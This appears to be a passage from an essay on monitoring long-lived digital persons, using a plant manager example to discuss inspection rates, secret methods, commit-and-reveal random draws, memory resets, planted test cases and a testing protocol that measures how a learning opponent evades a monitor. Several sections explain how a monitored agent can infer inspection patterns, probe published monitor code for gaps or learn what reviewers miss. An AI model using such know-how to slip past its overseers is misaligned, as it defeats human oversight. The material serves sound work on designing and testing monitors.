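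*Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (Güçlü, Bose and Başar, 2026) proves that, in one standard model, no learning method can fully solve this problem. The follower has a budget for manipulation, which limits the sum of the squared differences between his actions and those that would suit him best at the moment. With no budget, the leader's loss under the best learning method grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. With a larger budget, the loss grows in proportion to the budget under any method, until it is as large as the number of rounds. This happens because the more accurately a leader can tell two similar followers apart, the more one gains by imitating the other. The paper also finds that a little manipulation can help a leader whose method is biased, if the follower happens to push against the bias, but a leader shouldn't rely on this.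 At the plant, the owner can reduce the manager's room for manipulation by relying on facts the manager doesn't control, such as bank statements and customers' complaints.

### Four ways to treat a good record

The theory leaves the owner with several practical options. Little field evidence compares them for people who stay for decades, so the arguments for each are mostly about incentives.

The simplest option is never to relax the inspection rate, however good the person's record. Amin and colleagues note that a seller who offers the same price in every round gives the buyer no reason to lie. Likewise, a fixed inspection rate can't reward a faked record. A fixed price is even the best possible policy for a seller facing one patient buyer, provided the buyer's valuation never changes and the seller knows how likely each valuation is. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*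 (Albert, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this result the No Learning Theorem. The drawback of a fixed inspection rate is the burden on honest people. If the owner starts by inspecting 15 percent of acts when 6 percent would do, an honest manager undergoes 90 unnecessary inspections a day, or about 3.3 million in a century.

A second option is to inspect less often as a good record grows, but never below a fixed floor. In the earlier example with a gain of 1 and a loss of 19, any inspection rate above 5 percent deters violations. An owner who is unsure of these figures might start at 15 percent and lower the rate to 6 percent for a manager with a good record. If the figures are right, a manager can expect to lose more than it gains from a violation even at the floor, so a dishonest manager has no reason to build a good record in order to cheat later.

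Lowering the rate is dangerous if the figures are wrong. Suppose a violation actually gains the manager 3. At the starting rate, a violation is worth 0.85 × 3 − 0.15 × 19 = −0.3 on average, so the manager behaves well. At the floor, it is worth 0.94 × 3 − 0.06 × 19 = 1.68, so the manager gains by committing one. The owner can guard against this by lowering the rate only where something else limits the gain, such as on payments below a certain amount to suppliers the plant already knows.

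The owner can also relax inspections slowly. If each clean year reduces the inspection rate by a tenth, it takes nine years to fall from 15 percent to the floor. With a yearly discount factor of 0.95, a manager who is waiting to cheat would value the 1.68 at only 1.06 at the start, but with a factor of 0.99 the value would be 1.53. Slow relaxation therefore deters impatient people but does little against very patient ones. Losses may also show up while the rate is still fairly high, and the owner can then stop lowering it.

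Finally, an owner with a hundred unrelated managers could set each one's inspection rate from the records of the other ninety-nine. Amin and colleagues observe that if a seller sets each price in a similar way, using only the behaviour of earlier, different buyers, no buyer can gain by misleading the seller. The method works badly for copies who value each other's gains as much as their own, because they are in effect one patient person again. It can also be unfair, since a manager who has done nothing wrong may be inspected more because of what others did, and can't change that by behaving well.

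Pooled records are better for answering questions about the work than about the person. From the records of a hundred plants, an owner can learn that forged licences are most common among first-time customers who order late in the month. The owner can then target inspections at such orders in every plant without judging any manager's character. For an individual with a good record, the owner can sensibly reduce checks slowly to a fixed minimum, but only on acts that the owner could put right. Acts that nobody can undo should keep their full checks, however good the record.

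### Why a good record should count

Any relaxation of monitoring rewards a patient impostor as much as an honest person, but refusing to relax it punishes the honest person for what an impostor might do. Close scrutiny of a human employee ends at retirement, while a digital person might face the same suspicion for centuries, whatever he or she did. This is a serious harm to someone with moral status, and it falls entirely on people who have done nothing wrong.

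Rewards can also improve behaviour directly. Albert and colleagues give an example with two rounds and two kinds of follower. In the first round, one kind gets 4 from the act he prefers and 3 from the act the leader prefers. The leader promises better second-round terms to anyone who chooses her preferred act, worth 5 to this follower instead of 4. He would lose 1 in the first round and gain 1 in the second, so he accepts if he breaks ties in the leader's favour. The offer doesn't attract the other kind of follower, so the leader also learns which kind she faces. Her average payoff per round is 5.38, compared with 5.17 under the best fixed policy.

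Albert and colleagues also show that such opportunities are common. In randomly generated games, the probability that a leader can profit from learning approaches 1 as the number of possible kinds of follower grows. This is compatible with the finding in *Is Knowledge Power?* (2024) that an uninformed player generally can't learn enough from strategic interaction alone to do as well as she would with full knowledge. Albert and colleagues ask only whether the leader can do better than with a fixed policy, and they assume that she knows how common each kind of follower is.

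In their general proof, the leader waits until the last round to use what she has learned, so anyone who imitates somebody else for the whole game loses more than they gain. A manager with no retirement date has no last round, so the proof doesn't carry over directly. They also measure success by the average result, and contrast this with earlier work in which a fixed policy was best for leaders who prepare for the worst case. Their result is therefore a better guide for invoices than for dangerous parts.

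Lighter inspection also gives the manager more to lose. Suppose it raises the value of the job from 1 unit a year to 1.1. At a yearly discount factor of 0.95, a manager dismissed for cheating then loses 20.9 units instead of 19, and the inspection rate needed to deter a theft worth 1 unit falls from 5 percent to about 4.6 percent. The effect is small, but it helps the owner.

The owner can reward a manager's good record without making violations harder to detect. Much of the burden of an inspection is the wait, so the owner could let the manager send out ordinary orders at once and have reviewers inspect the same share of them afterwards. The chance of catching a violation stays the same, and customers get their orders sooner. The owner could also reward the manager with more interesting work, better pay or a larger say in how the plant runs.

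The owner has to be bound by any reward it promises. If good results lead only to higher targets, workers learn to hold back, which economists call the ratchet effect. At the plant, a manager who reports an honest mistake and then faces years of extra inspections will be slower to report the next one. The owner should therefore state in advance what a good record earns, how long the reward takes to earn and what would end it, and should treat a promptly reported mistake very differently from a hidden one.

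## What a monitored person may be kept from knowing

An owner who promises to reward a good record has to tell the manager what counts as one, and the manager can fairly ask to know more. Earlier sections estimated how much a secret helps the owner and how long it lasts, but not whether the owner is entitled to keep it. That depends on what the owner hides: the rules, the existence of the monitoring, its methods, or the timing of the checks. At the plant, a rule might forbid selling a restricted part to a customer without a licence. The monitoring might be a program that reads every order, and its method might be to check orders most closely when the customer opened an account that month. The timing would include whether a reviewer will open a particular order, such as order 417.

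### Hidden rules and hidden monitors

Secrecy about rules is the hardest to defend. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller imagines a king, Rex, who writes a legal code and decides cases by it but keeps it a state secret. Rex's subjects can obey the code only by luck, and Fuller holds that a ruler who completely fails to publish the rules has made no law at all. He thought publication worthwhile even if few people read the laws, because those few can criticise them and notice when officials ignore them.

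Fuller's argument covers anything for which the owner might punish the manager. It doesn't obviously cover methods of detecting violations, since nobody has to obey those. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016), an article on overseeing automated decisions, gives the example of the American tax authority, which may look for features of a tax return that were associated with evasion in past audits. Taxpayers can obey the rule to pay their tax without knowing those features.

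A secret monitoring method can turn into a secret rule, though. Suppose the monitor treats invoices for round amounts as suspicious, and the owner fines the manager for each one. The manager is then subject to a secret rule against round invoices. A hidden warning sign can justify a closer look, but the owner should penalise the manager only if the reviewer then finds a breach of a published rule.

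Hiding the existence of monitoring raises a different objection. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is incompatible with being made public. An owner who secretly reads the manager's messages and relies on the manager not knowing could hardly announce that policy. The owner also gives up deterrence, because monitoring that nobody suspects can catch violations but can't discourage them.

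Kant's test applies to the principle and not to each act under it, so some acts may be kept secret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) illustrates this with American freedom of information law, under which an agency may sometimes refuse even to confirm that a document exists. The public can still debate the rule that allows such refusals. Similarly, the owner could keep a particular check secret while it is under way, but announce beforehand that covert checks are possible where there is evidence of a serious offence, that an outside judge must approve each one, and that the manager will hear about it afterwards.

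Passing Kant's publicity test proves fairly little, however. Kant offered it only as a way to recognise injustice, and in his own examples a principle fails when announcing it would defeat its purpose. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a despot too strong for anyone to resist could announce almost any principle without defeating its purpose. The same is largely true of an owner who can erase the manager at will.

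Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, thought that secrecy could sometimes make an otherwise wrong act right, and that people should keep this doctrine itself fairly quiet. He argued, for example, that a few lies might do good, but that if everyone recognised them as legitimate, people would become less reluctant to lie. The plant's owner might reason similarly about overlooking pricing errors below $5, which does no harm until managers hear of it.

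But Sidgwick's argument depends on the secret lasting. A manager who performs 1,000 acts a day would notice the leniency after a few dozen small errors, and would learn at the same time that the owner's stated rules aren't the real ones. An owner who reasons like Sidgwick should usually expect a manager whose career lasts centuries to find out.

### Methods and timing

Secret timing is much easier to justify. A raid on the local mafia would fail if the police announced its date, but that hardly makes the raid unjust. The police can publish their policy of making unannounced raids and keep each date secret. The owner can likewise announce a 5 percent inspection rate without saying which orders reviewers will open.

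John Rawls's idea of public rules, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), supports the same distinction. Rawls wanted people to know as much about their institutions as they would if they had agreed to the rules themselves. A manager who had agreed to random inspections would know the rate, the offences and the penalties, but would also have agreed not to know the result of the next draw, because predictable inspections are pointless.

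It is harder to decide whether to keep monitoring methods secret. Kroll and colleagues list several reasons to do so, including trade secrets, other people's private data and the risk that people will game the methods. They add that gaming is most likely where a sign is weakly related to what it measures and easy to change. A dishonest customer can avoid the new-account check by waiting a month, but faking years of bank records is much harder. Secrecy therefore helps an owner most with the weakest methods, and only until the manager works them out. An owner who hides a method should set a date for replacing it with one that still works when the manager knows about it.

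Secret methods also give the owner power that the manager can't contest. Republican philosophers such as Philip Pettit hold that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time and nobody could stop him. By that standard, somebody independent must be able to examine a secret monitor and overrule the owner, even if the owner uses it fairly.

This objection doesn't require the owner to publish every method. An outside overseer could know them all and hear the manager's appeals. The manager should still get the reasons for any penalty, even though those reasons reveal something about the monitor, because it is very hard to answer an accusation without knowing its basis. The owner has a better case for withholding the reasons for a brief check that found nothing.

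### Never knowing whether anyone is watching

In the 1780s the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed the panopticon, a circular prison with an inspector's tower in the middle. The inspector could see into every cell, but blinds kept the prisoners from seeing whether anyone was in the tower. Bentham accepted that nobody could watch every prisoner all the time, and he thought the next best thing was for prisoners never to be able to rule out being watched. In *Discipline and Punish* (1975), Michel Foucault argued that a person in this position ends up enforcing the rules on himself.

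A long-lived prisoner could see through a simple version of this. Suppose somebody is in the tower one day in ten and reprimands every breach they see. A prisoner who commits one trivial breach a day would get about 36 reprimands in a year, enough to estimate that the tower is occupied on roughly 7 to 13 percent of days. As a partial answer, Bentham suggested that the inspector pick one unruly prisoner, silently note several offences and later read out the whole list. A quiet day would then no longer show that the tower was empty.

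The panopticon hides both the rate and the timing of inspections, while the random inspections described earlier hide only the timing. The difference matters to an honest manager, who can plan around a known rate, such as 5 percent of orders, and stop wondering. Without knowing the rate, the manager has to treat every act as watched. Over 300 years at the plant, that would be about 110 million acts, of which reviewers might have looked at 5.5 million.

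There is no evidence about how a person would be affected by centuries of not knowing when they are being watched. They might avoid anything unusual, including useful experiments and harmless jokes, and never find out what they are like when nobody is watching. Human employees go home at night, but a digital person may live on the same computers where they work, so an owner could extend the uncertainty to every conversation and idle thought.

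The owner can limit this harm by stating exactly where monitoring stops. For example, the owner might check orders and payments unpredictably but never monitor the manager's letters to friends or hours off duty. Inspections of orders remain just as effective when the manager is certain that other parts of life are private. The owner's word is not enough to provide that certainty, so the manager needs a way to verify it.

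Bentham wanted the prison open to visitors so that the public could watch the inspectors in the tower too. Later accounts often leave this out, but it is the part of his design most directly relevant to unchecked power.

### An inspector who forgets

Some monitoring would protect digital persons. Bostrom and Shulman point out that somebody could create, imprison, copy, mistreat or kill digital minds inside a private computer without anyone outside noticing. They compare the protection such minds may need to the services that guard children against abuse. They suggest that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can house minds, including by monitoring privately owned computers. They offer all these ideas tentatively.

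The power to inspect computers for criminal activity could easily destroy privacy. Bostrom and Shulman propose using a digital mind as the inspector. It would have full access to the computer, report whether criminal activity is taking place, and then discard its memories of the inspection. Its source code might be open so that all parties could verify how it works.

This could preserve a lot of privacy, because a yes-or-no report reveals at most one bit of information. If the inspector visits daily and finds a crime once in a thousand visits, its reports reveal only about four bits a year on average, however much it saw. But a single answer can reveal something very private if the owner chooses the question. The owner can fairly ask whether the manager has forged a licence, but not whether the manager dislikes the owner. The list of questions therefore has to be public and hard to change.

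Forgetting also has drawbacks. Like the reset supervisors described earlier, this inspector can't spot an offence spread over several visits. It also can't later explain a mistaken report. As a digital mind, it may have moral status of its own. Losing the memory of an hour's work seems a minor harm if it agreed to this, but a life made up entirely of such hours would be much harder to justify.

Bostrom and Shulman also argue that freedom of thought, speech and reproduction would need adapting for AIs with superhuman abilities in those areas. They compare this to campaign finance laws, which can restrict how billionaires use their freedom of speech. As the first section explained, the danger that a mind might abuse conscious beings within itself could justify looking inside it, but it doesn't justify the plant's owner reading the thoughts of a manager who only handles orders.

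An owner might also learn those thoughts without reading them. Bostrom and Shulman imagine an AI that builds an accurate model of somebody's inner life from their public behaviour, and suggest that it could violate privacy merely by thinking. A monitor with ten years of the manager's orders and messages might be able to do the same. The owner therefore needs limits on what the monitor may infer as well as on what it may collect.

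### Open code and secret draws

Publishing an inspector's code lets the manager confirm that the inspector does what the owner claims, but it also lets a dishonest manager study the code for as long as they like. Suppose the inspector mishandles one order in a million. In ordinary work, the manager would come across such an order about once in 2.7 years. With a copy of the code and a computer that tests 1,000 invented orders a second, the manager would find one in about 17 minutes on average, without anyone at the plant seeing an odd order.

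An owner can publish the monitor's code only if the monitor still works when the manager knows that code, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires. One way to ensure this is to keep the random draws secret until they no longer matter.

The manager still has to trust that the draws are fair. Kroll and colleagues explain that even full disclosure can't prove this if the program takes fresh random numbers from its computer, because nobody can rerun it to check whether it really produced a given result. An owner could inspect a manager out of spite and claim the choice was random. They discuss the lottery through which the United States grants 50,000 visas a year, where some applicants suspect favouritism and the program's design makes it impossible to prove them wrong.

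The solution uses a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope in public view. Publishing the commitment fixes a value without revealing it. Later, the sender reveals the value and a key, so anyone can confirm that the value hasn't changed. *Accountable Algorithms*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, applies this to an airport that searches 5 percent of passengers at random. The same steps would work at the plant.

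1. Before work starts, the monitor picks a secret number *R* and publishes a commitment to it.
2. The owner and the manager then roll dice in front of witnesses to get a second number, *Q*. The monitor adds the two to get the day's key, *K* = *R* + *Q*.
3. When an order is final, the monitor puts *K* and the order's number into a public formula, which answers "inspect" for about 5 percent of orders in a pattern that looks random.
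4. After work, the monitor reveals *R*. The manager checks it against the commitment, adds *Q*, and reruns the formula for all 1,000 orders.

Suppose *R* is 37 and the dice give 25, so *K* is 62. The manager can't predict the inspections, because 37 is still secret during the day. The owner can't choose them, because 37 was already in the envelope when the dice fell. If the dice had come first, the owner could have picked 55 to get a key of 80. Real keys have dozens of digits so that nobody can find them by trying every possibility.

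The order numbers must also be protected from tampering. The owner's program has *K* all day, so an owner who could renumber orders could give a disliked customer a number that leads to an inspection. Kroll and colleagues note the same risk in the visa lottery, where officials could assign winning record numbers after the draw. Numbering each order automatically as it arrives prevents this.

If inspections can wait until evening, the plant can use a simpler method that needs no secret. It could finalise its orders at five o'clock and use that night's lottery numbers to choose which ones to inspect. Educated Guesswork, a technology blog, says that the starting number for a public random audit must be verifiable, unpredictable in advance and outside the control of anyone who might cheat. It cites an internet standards body that selects committee members using lottery results or the last digits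 of stock prices. Commit-and-reveal is needed when the monitor must decide on each order immediately.

### What the proof leaves open

As Princeton CITP stresses, this method detects cheating afterwards but doesn't prevent it. An owner could also refuse to open the envelope, or claim to have lost the key. Kroll and colleagues observe that an overseer would then know that something was wrong but not what, and might assume the worst. A contract at the plant could likewise treat every unopened commitment as a breach. The proof also shows only that the monitor selected the right orders, so separate evidence is needed that a reviewer read them.

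Revealing the draws also has a drawback for the owner, because it helps the manager learn which mistakes reviewers miss. Suppose the manager wants to know whether reviewers always notice a certain kind of mistake or never do. While the draws stay secret, an unflagged mistake is weak evidence, because there is a 95 percent chance that nobody looked. The manager would need about 90 of them to reach odds of 100 to 1 in favor of "never". Once the manager knows which orders reviewers opened, a single inspected mistake that passed rules out "always", and it takes only about 20 mistakes on average for one to be inspected. The owner can reduce the problem by revealing each day's draws only after replacing the reviewers' checklist.

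Kroll and colleagues describe a tool that discloses less, the zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why. The owner makes separate cryptographic commitments to the monitor's policy, the facts of an order and the verdict. The proof then shows that applying the policy to the facts gives the verdict, while keeping all three secret. A court could later order the owner to open the commitments. The owner can therefore keep some of the method secret too, although such proofs can be slow for some uses.

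The same tool can test for some kinds of discrimination. Kroll and colleagues give the example of proving that a credit score would be the same if the applicant's gender were reversed. The plant's owner might prove that the monitor would have given the same verdict on an order from a human manager. This would partly satisfy Bostrom and Shulman's principle that two beings who differ only in what they are made of have the same moral status.

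But a policy can be unjust even if its draws are fair and its verdicts are consistent. Kroll and colleagues say so, and Kim (2017) presses the point in a reply to them, *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*. Bias often comes from wider social processes rather than the code, so randomisation can't guarantee its absence. Reviewers who distrust digital persons could open exactly the 5 percent of orders that were drawn and still judge them harshly. The manager needs to be able to appeal against the judgement as well as check the draw.

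### Erasing what the person has learned

An owner could leave the monitor visible but limit what the manager remembers about it. This could improve security, since the frequent resets that Finnveden and colleagues describe would erase any tally of flags and inspections.

Resets give a monitor limited protection. In the earlier example, the manager needed about 276 observations to tell a lenient monitor from a strict one. At 1,000 relevant acts a day, the manager would collect that many before each nightly reset. Resets work better for rarer acts. At twenty a day, the odds in favor of the correct answer would reach only 1.4 to 1 by evening. Even then, the manager could learn the rest from old order files, from customers or from copies who hadn't been reset. Denying the manager all of these would make the manager's job nearly impossible.

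A manager who forgets each day also creates new dangers. A customer who finds a lie that works can repeat it every morning. Deterrence also weakens, because the manager may not care about losing a future they won't remember. If dismissal costs the manager only the rest of the day's pay instead of 19 years' pay, the inspection rate needed to deter a theft worth a year's pay rises from 5 percent to over 99 percent. The manager may have less to gain from a theft they will forget by morning, but they could still be stealing for somebody else.

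The objection from identity depends on what makes somebody the same person over time. John Locke tied this to memory, and Derek Parfit to a wider set of connections in memory, intention and character, which can be stronger or weaker. On views like these, erasing an afternoon is a small loss, but erasing ten years comes close to ending one person's life and starting another's. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar hold that exercising the capacities for personhood takes a whole life, so nightly resets might prevent a person from developing at all.

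The owner might reply that the manager agreed to the resets. Bostrom and Shulman hold that an AI capable of informed consent shouldn't work without it, but that consent isn't always enough. Somebody could design a mind to consent, or make vast numbers of copies of an unusually compliant one. Resets make this worse, because a manager restored to the state in which they said yes will probably say yes again every morning, and these repeated agreements add little to the first.

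As one safeguard for changes to a mind, Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting an earlier saved state observe the effects and approve or veto them. This would give the decision about erasure to the wrong person, because the manager with ten years of memories bears nearly all of the loss from a reset and the earlier state bears none. The later person should have the veto, and should be able to use it up to the moment of the reset.

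Erasure can also harm the manager in ways that the manager can't report. Friends and customers would remember a manager who no longer knew them. A mistreated manager would forget the mistreatment, which makes resets attractive to an abusive owner. The ethical warning by Finnveden and colleagues about using such methods on human minds applies equally to any system that may have moral status, so an owner can't dismiss it just because the manager's status is uncertain.

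If a brief reset were unavoidable, the owner could at least store the memories instead of destroying them. Bostrom and Shulman propose preserving the states of early AIs so that they can later be compensated for restrictions placed on them for public safety. At the plant, a memory about a monitor stops being dangerous once the owner retires that monitor, so an outside trustee could hold the memory until then and give it back. It is uncertain whether anyone could cleanly separate such a memory from the rest of a mind or restore it later. In nearly every case, the owner would do better to replace the monitor, which also makes the manager's knowledge out of date. If the monitor is a program without moral status, replacing it doesn't require anyone to lose part of their life.

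## Checking whether the monitoring still works after years

An owner who replaces monitors instead of erasing memories has to know when a monitor has stopped working. A manager's clean record is poor evidence that the monitor still works, because a dishonest manager who understands the monitor may have a clean record too.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose that of 1,000 digital persons in jobs like the manager's, 900 are honest, 50 are dishonest and careless, and 50 are dishonest and familiar with the monitor. Over ten years, the monitor catches a careless one with probability 0.99 and a familiar one with probability 0.05, and it never accuses an honest one. On average, 900 honest persons, 0.5 careless ones and 47.5 familiar ones finish the decade with clean records. The chance that somebody with a clean record is dishonest and familiar with the monitor is therefore

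47.5/(900 + 0.5 + 47.5) ≈ 5.0 percent,

the same as at the start. The clean decade does rule out nearly all the careless ones, which halves the overall chance of dishonesty from 10 percent to about 5. But another clean decade would lower it only to 4.8 percent, and even less if the familiar ones kept getting harder to catch.

A different kind of check can provide much more evidence than further clean years from the old monitor. Suppose a new check has a probability of 0.8 of exposing a person who cheats and is familiar with the old monitor. One clean result then lowers the chance that the person is such a cheat from 5 percent to about 1 percent. The old monitor would need more than 300 further clean years to lower it as much.

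### Measures the person can't see

The field researchers used satellites and undercover shoppers to get evidence that didn't depend on the inspectors. At the plant, the owner could use the bank's list of accounts paid, a count of the material left in the store, or customers' reports of what arrived. The manager shouldn't be able to see or alter the results. These checks should also use different data from the monitor's, since otherwise both may miss the same violations. The owner can announce that the checks exist without saying what they measure.

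A second measure also helps estimate how much the monitor misses. If the second measure finds 15 violations in a year and the monitor had caught five of them, the monitor detects about a third of violations. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 15 to 60 percent. It is probably in the lower part of that range if both measures tend to find the same obvious violations.

The owner can also compare inspected orders with uninspected ones. If the monitor randomly selects orders for inspection after they are final, both groups should have problems at the same rate. If the rate is lower among inspected orders, the manager may be able to predict which orders will be inspected. Reviewers' corrections could also lower that rate, so the owner has to compare the orders as the manager submitted them. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between problem rates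 of 1 percent and 2 percent, the owner needs about 2,300 orders in each group. At 50 inspections a day, that takes about 46 days.

### How many hidden checks are enough

Sometimes the owner only wants to know how common violations could be. A hidden check thoroughly examines a randomly chosen act without the manager's knowledge. If a fraction *p* of all acts are violations, the chance that *n* hidden checks find none is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5 percent with *p* = 0.01 gives *n* = ln 0.05/ln 0.99, or about 298. So if about 300 checks find no violation, the owner can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 percent.

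The general formula for the upper limit is 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who reported operations with no complications. A surgeon with 100 such operations can rule out only a complication rate above 3 percent.

The manager performs 365,000 acts a year, so a limit of 1 percent still allows up to 3,650 violations. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million clean checks, or most of the manager's acts in a decade. The calculation assumes that a check always finds a violation if there is one. If checks find only 80 percent of violations, the owner needs about 375 checks for the 1 percent limit.

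The result is valid only if the manager can't recognise the checks. If the manager recognises 90 percent of the 300 checks and behaves well in those, only about 30 are informative, and the limit rises to nearly 10 percent. If the manager recognises them all, clean checks prove nothing about the other acts. The owner can largely avoid this by choosing which orders to check after they are finished and working from copies of the records, so that no order takes longer than usual.

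Checks can also leak information, so they count against the same query budget as the monitor's ordinary responses. If the budget is 500 informative responses, 300 checks that visibly delay orders use more than half of it. Checks on copied records use almost none of it until one finds a violation and the owner acts on it. Unless a finding is urgent, the owner can raise it along with other findings when the monitor is due for replacement.

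### Planted cases that test the monitor

Hidden checks measure the manager's conduct, but the owner also needs to test the monitor. A tester can insert a forged order into the stream the monitor reads and see whether the monitor raises an alarm. The response should go to the tester, not the manager, because a manager who is notified of an unfamiliar order will learn that a test took place and how the monitor responded. The tester must also keep the forged order out of the manager's record.

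Human reviewers need such tests even if the manager has learned nothing about the monitoring. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites a visual search experiment in which people missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that targets in cancer screening and airport baggage checks are often rarer than that. If the manager is honest, reviewers may have nothing to find for years, and they may become worse at spotting real problems.

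The Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory, has tested its analysts with planted cases since 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the center's quality staff invented suspects, prepared evidence and sent it in through the police property room. By 2018 the staff aimed to make planted cases 5 percent of casework. Analysts had completed 901 planted cases by the end of that year, all satisfactorily.

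The analysts recognised 51 cases as tests, from clues such as unusually neat handwriting on forms and, in one case, a gun from the laboratory's own collection. The laboratory gave analysts a gift card for spotting a test and charged them $1 for a wrong guess. Their explanations of how they spotted tests helped the quality staff make better ones, but Hundl and colleagues say the reward also made analysts highly alert to the programme. An owner who copies this scheme should count recognised tests separately, since they show only how reviewers behave when they know somebody is watching.

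Success also depends on how the owner scores uncertain answers. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) covers 51 planted cases in which examiners compared bullets and cartridge cases. The examiners never declared a false match or ruled out a true one, but they called 119 of 386 matching pairs and 106 of 143 non-matching pairs inconclusive. The laboratory accepted these answers, partly because it had deliberately chosen some difficult evidence. At the plant, "inconclusive" is a safe answer only if the order waits for somebody else to check it. If the order goes ahead, the owner should count the answer as a miss.

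Planted cases may also make reviewers better at finding real violations. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10 percent of the real trials. Students found more of the real Ts when the researchers added 50 trials with feedback, many or all of which contained a T. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it appeared in the added trials. Practice on forged licences may therefore do little to help a reviewer spot false suppliers. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting test cases did no better than having two people screen each image, so the owner shouldn't treat planted cases as a substitute for a second reviewer.

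The tests themselves need checking too. In 2017, the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security reported in *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* that covert tests of airport checkpoints had found weaknesses in the screeners' performance and equipment. But GAO, the US government's audit office, noted in 2019 that TSA, which runs the checkpoints, had found deficiencies in its own covert testing in 2015. In Houston, a drug test result that seemed wrong turned out to be right, because the quality staff had accidentally contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine.

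Planted cases also become less reliable as tests if engineers keep adjusting the monitor to them, as Dwork and colleagues showed for secret test cases. The owner should therefore keep some cases that the engineers have never seen.

### Looking again with a stronger monitor

An owner who keeps old records can re-examine them later with better methods, as sports officials do with athletes' samples. According to the International Testing Agency (2022), re-analysis of samples from the London 2012 Olympics led to 73 sanctioned doping violations and the withdrawal of 31 medals. *Doping practices in international weightlifting* counts 61 violations that re-analysis found among weightlifters from the 2008 and 2012 Games, 34 of them by medallists. These athletes had passed the tests used at the time, but newer tests could detect some steroids for twice as long. *The impact of sample retention and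 further analysis on doping behavior* cites a count of 134 violations that affected medals at Summer Games between 1968 and 2012. Re-analysis uncovered 57 percent of them.

The International Olympic Committee selected 1,053 samples from the Beijing 2008 Games for re-analysis, out of 4,800 tests, and had issued 62 sanctions by March 2017 (IOC, 2017). That is about 6 percent of the selected samples. The first tests therefore missed a lot, but the figures don't show how common doping was. Officials can use new intelligence to decide which samples to re-analyse, so the percentage may not apply to the others.

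*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how much fraud normally goes undetected. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after its client Enron came under investigation in 2001. About a fifth of large American listed companies had used Andersen, and new auditors, journalists and investors then examined them much more closely. The economists compared how often frauds came to light at these companies and at others, counting only frauds that began before the extra scrutiny could deter them.

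Let *F* be the share of companies committing fraud, *d* the chance of detection in normal times and *D* the chance under the extra scrutiny. Fraud is then detected at rates *Fd* and *FD* in the two groups, and dividing the first by the second gives *d*/*D*. Since *D* can't exceed 1, *d* can't exceed this ratio. Dyck and colleagues estimate the ratio at 0.33, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 0.45, so normal monitoring probably catches at most a third of frauds. The cases are alleged frauds, since companies usually settle before a verdict. The method assumes that fraud was equally common among Andersen's clients and other companies, which earlier studies support.

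The plant's owner can avoid that assumption by choosing old orders at random for the stronger review. If ordinary inspections found violations in two orders per thousand and the stronger review finds them in six per thousand, ordinary inspections caught at most a third of the orders with violations.

A later review can also deter a patient person, who expects to be there when it happens. At a yearly discount factor of 0.95, a loss of 19 units in ten years counts as about 11 today, and at 0.99 as about 17. But the review comes too late to stop a dangerous part from leaving the plant, and it requires keeping detailed records about somebody for years. According to the International Testing Agency's *Re-analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012* (2022), anti-doping rules limited re-analysis to eight years for the London samples and ten for samples collected since 2015. Digital persons need similar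 limits, or they could face punishment centuries later for acts they can no longer explain.

### Plotting detection against exposure

Planted cases written by people who have never studied the monitor show only how well it works against someone who doesn't know it. To find out how well it works against someone who has watched it for years, testers need an opponent that learns how the monitor behaves.

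1. They set up a monitor with a new secret part, and a test opponent that starts with only the information the owner has published.
2. The opponent handles mock orders, sees the responses that a real manager would see, and keeps its memory between rounds.
3. After 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 responses, the testers save the opponent's state, give it a set of harmful tasks and record what share the monitor detects.
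4. They restore the saved state, so that the harmful tasks add nothing to the opponent's experience, and continue with mock orders.
5. They repeat the test with new opponents and new secrets, and run a comparison group whose memory they erase after every round.

The opponent should be a program without moral status, because the test repeatedly erases its experience. The testers then plot the detection rate against the number of responses the opponent has seen. Suppose the monitor detects 80, 70, 60 and 50 percent of harmful acts at the four points, but 80 percent at every point in the group without memory. An ordinary test that reset the opponent each time would have shown 80 percent and missed the decline.

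With 400 harmful tasks at each point, the measured rate has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. But if one opponent attempts all 400, the result depends heavily on what that opponent happened to learn. Giving twenty opponents twenty tasks each shows more clearly how much learning varies.

The curve can also show which part of the monitor the opponent has learned to evade. If inspections use fresh random draws, the share of harmful acts selected for inspection should stay the same however many responses the opponent has seen. If that share falls, the opponent has found a way to predict the draws. If it stays level while total detection falls, the opponent has probably learned what reviewers miss.

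### How far the curve can be extended

At the plant, 10,000 responses take only ten days, and ten years bring 3.65 million. The test's four data points are consistent with three different outcomes over that time. Detection could keep falling by 10 percentage points with each tenfold increase in responses, reaching about 24 percent after ten years. It could level off at 50 percent because the opponent has learned everything useful. Or it could drop almost to zero when the opponent discovers a gap too rare to have appeared in the test.

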